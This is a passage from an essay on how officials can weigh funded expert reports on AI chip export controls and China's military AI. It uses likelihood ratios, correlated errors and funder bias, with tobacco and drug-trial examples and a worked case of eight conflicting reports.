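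The formula also shows why opposed funders are valuable. Two experts whose errors are unrelated are worth more than ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the two tend to err in opposite directions, r is negative, and at r = −0.2 they are worth 2.5 independent experts. A chip maker's consultant and an analyst at an institute that favours export controls may both be biased, but the average of their estimates could be more accurate than the consensus of a panel that one donor selected.

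### Facts, judgements and forecasts

Some claims can be checked, such as how many advanced AI chips a company shipped to China last year. Readers can compare a report with customs records, company accounts and court cases about smuggling, and the more they check, the less the funder matters. These records have gaps, since accounts may show where a company sent the invoice but not where the chips ended up. Still, two analysts with funders on opposing sides can at least argue about the same gap.

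Accurate facts can mislead if the author chose them to suit a conclusion. Reutlinger describes a year-long study of the arthritis drug Celebrex, funded by the drug's maker. The published results suggested it had fewer side effects than older drugs, but they covered only the first six months. Over the whole study, Celebrex had no advantage. A report on chip shipments could mislead in the same way by ending just before a surge. Readers should ask why the data start and stop where they do, particularly if the funder would prefer those dates.

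Analysts disagree about China's intentions. One who says that Beijing wants military AI to take Taiwan, or only to deter the United States, is interpreting speeches, budgets and exercises that fit both views. Even a disinterested expert might be only slightly more likely to reach the right answer than the wrong one. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the expert's conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A 0.3 chance that a funded expert would report the same conclusion regardless of the evidence lowers the ratio to 1.24. Ten such reports should barely change a reader's view if they all rely on the same speeches.

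Definitions can also settle a contested judgement before the evidence comes in. Reutlinger quotes the court testimony of Sheldon Sommers, a scientist paid by the tobacco industry. Sommers denied that smoking caused lung cancer "in the scientific sense", by which he meant that a cause must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Under that definition, a single smoker who never developed lung cancer would show that smoking does not cause it. An analyst can likewise decide the question of aggressive intent in advance by accepting only a signed order as proof, or by treating every new weapon as proof.

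It helps to break such a judgement into parts. It is easier to check whether China has bought a certain kind of drone, or rehearsed using it in a landing, than to check what its leaders want. Goldman also suggests watching how the experts deal with each other's arguments. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves the main ones unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns against being impressed by quick, fluent replies, which debaters can rehearse.

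Most people cannot check a forecast when an analyst makes it, but they can easily check it later. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can work out today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject, and a novice can recognise this without understanding the method.

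With a track record, the reader also doesn't have to guess how strongly a funder influences an analyst, because the record already reflects both the analyst's knowledge and any bias. Suppose an unbiased analyst raises a false alarm in 20 percent of the cases where no threat exists, and a biased one does so in 44 percent, as in the power grid example. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 25 such cases. Quarterly forecasts of chip production could provide that many, but wars over Taiwan never will. Success with chip forecasts may also be a poor guide to an analyst's judgement of war.

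### Four objections

A funder's interest in a conclusion is a reason to give a report less weight, but not to conclude that it is false, since an arms maker can pay for a report that is entirely true. Bias moves a report's likelihood ratio towards 1 but never below it. An official who learns that an interested party funded an alarming report should therefore be less moved by it, but should not think the threat less likely than they did before reading it. The exception is a report whose arguments are so weak that they suggest no better ones exist.

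The objection is stronger for readers who can follow the evidence themselves. Reutlinger argues that biased research is at fault when it makes false claims about how well the data support a hypothesis, and a reader can check that without knowing who paid. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* makes the related point that once we know the arguments fully, we learn very little more from the authority of the person making them. A congressional aide with a four-page summary doesn't know the arguments fully and hasn't seen the data the author left out, so the funder remains relevant.

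Everyone is funded by someone, as people also object, but funders differ in what they stand to gain. A research council has far less at stake in chip policy than Nvidia does. If no analyst is free of interests, it becomes more important to find analysts whose interests conflict with each other's.

This objection is harder to answer when it applies to a whole field. Goldman notes that researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they compete with other fields for money. Everyone who studies AI threats, whoever pays them, benefits when governments take those threats seriously. Conflict between chip makers and AI-risk philanthropies doesn't cancel that bias. An official may need to ask people outside the field, such as the engineers who run the power grid.

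Defenders of funded experts reply that insiders know more. They often do, but whether that is enough depends on how likely they are to report a threat regardless of the evidence. An insider judging only by the evidence might report a threat with a probability of 0.99 if it is real and 0.01 if it isn't. If the insider also has a 0.3 chance of reporting a threat regardless of the evidence, a report is only 3.2 times as likely when the threat is real as when it isn't. That ratio is lower than the 4 of a less skilled outsider with no interest in the answer. If the chance is only 0.05, the insider's ratio is about 17. Former officials and company engineers are therefore well worth hearing on questions where they have little to gain, and on any question when they speak against their interests. Classified knowledge is harder to weigh, because outsiders can't see how skilled the insider is.

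The strongest objection to discounting is that people can use it to dismiss whatever they dislike. A sceptic can assign a 0.9 chance of bias to reports from AI-risk philanthropies and 0.1 to reports from chip makers, which gives likelihood ratios of 1.07 and 2.9 for equally good work. A believer can do the reverse. Experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch suggest that this happens naturally, since participants at first trusted a source less when it reported something that seemed unlikely. That is partly rational, because unreliable sources do say more unlikely things. But someone already certain that AI is harmless could use the same reasoning to ignore every warning.

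A reader can guard against this by choosing the discount before learning the conclusion, and by applying the same discount to any funder with a similar stake. The reader can also try several values. If 0.1 and 0.5 lead to the same decision, the argument about the funder's influence doesn't matter much. If they lead to different decisions, the reader has reason to look for better evidence.

### Questions for a reader

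Some philosophers doubt that non-experts can do any of this well. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that judging the experts reliably leads a novice to a better-justified belief. Officials can't wait for the philosophers to agree, though, and they have some advantages over the public. They can question authors, ask to see data and commission a second study. They could begin with these questions:

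- Who gains if people believe this conclusion, and would the institute have published the opposite one?
- Do institutes with opposed funders agree? With the numbers used for the power grid, a warning from an analyst whose funder wants alarm and another from an analyst whose funder wants calm are together worth 1.95 × 4, or 7.8. Two warnings paid for by the same alarmist funder would be worth about 2.3.
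- Did each report gather its own evidence, or do they all lead back to one dataset, model or interview?
- Has a capable critic who would lose from the conclusion tried to refute it, and did the authors answer? *Addressing Industry-Funded Research with Criteria for Objectivity* (2022) finds that effective criticism offers more help with industry-funded work than transparency or reproducibility, which both have significant limits.
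- Which parts can somebody check now, and which forecasts have dates on them?

Suppose an official has eight reports on whether export controls have slowed a rival's military AI. Five say yes, but they share a donor that favours the controls and use the same import data. Two say no, and a chip maker paid for both. The eighth also says yes, and it comes from a university group that had research council money and did its own interviews with engineers. Someone who counted six against two, and treated every report as independent with a likelihood ratio of 4, would get a combined ratio of 4⁴ = 256 in favour of yes.

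If there is a 0.3 chance of a shared cause on each side, the five reports count for a factor of 1.76 in favour and the chip maker's two for a factor of about 2.3 against, so the seven together are very slight evidence that the controls did not work. The university report multiplies the result by 4, for a total of about 3.1. An official who began undecided should therefore be about 76 percent confident that the controls worked, rather than more than 99 percent. A second study that agreed, with its own data and a funder with no stake in the answer, would raise that confidence to 93 percent, while five more reports from the first donor's institutes would, if anything, lower it.
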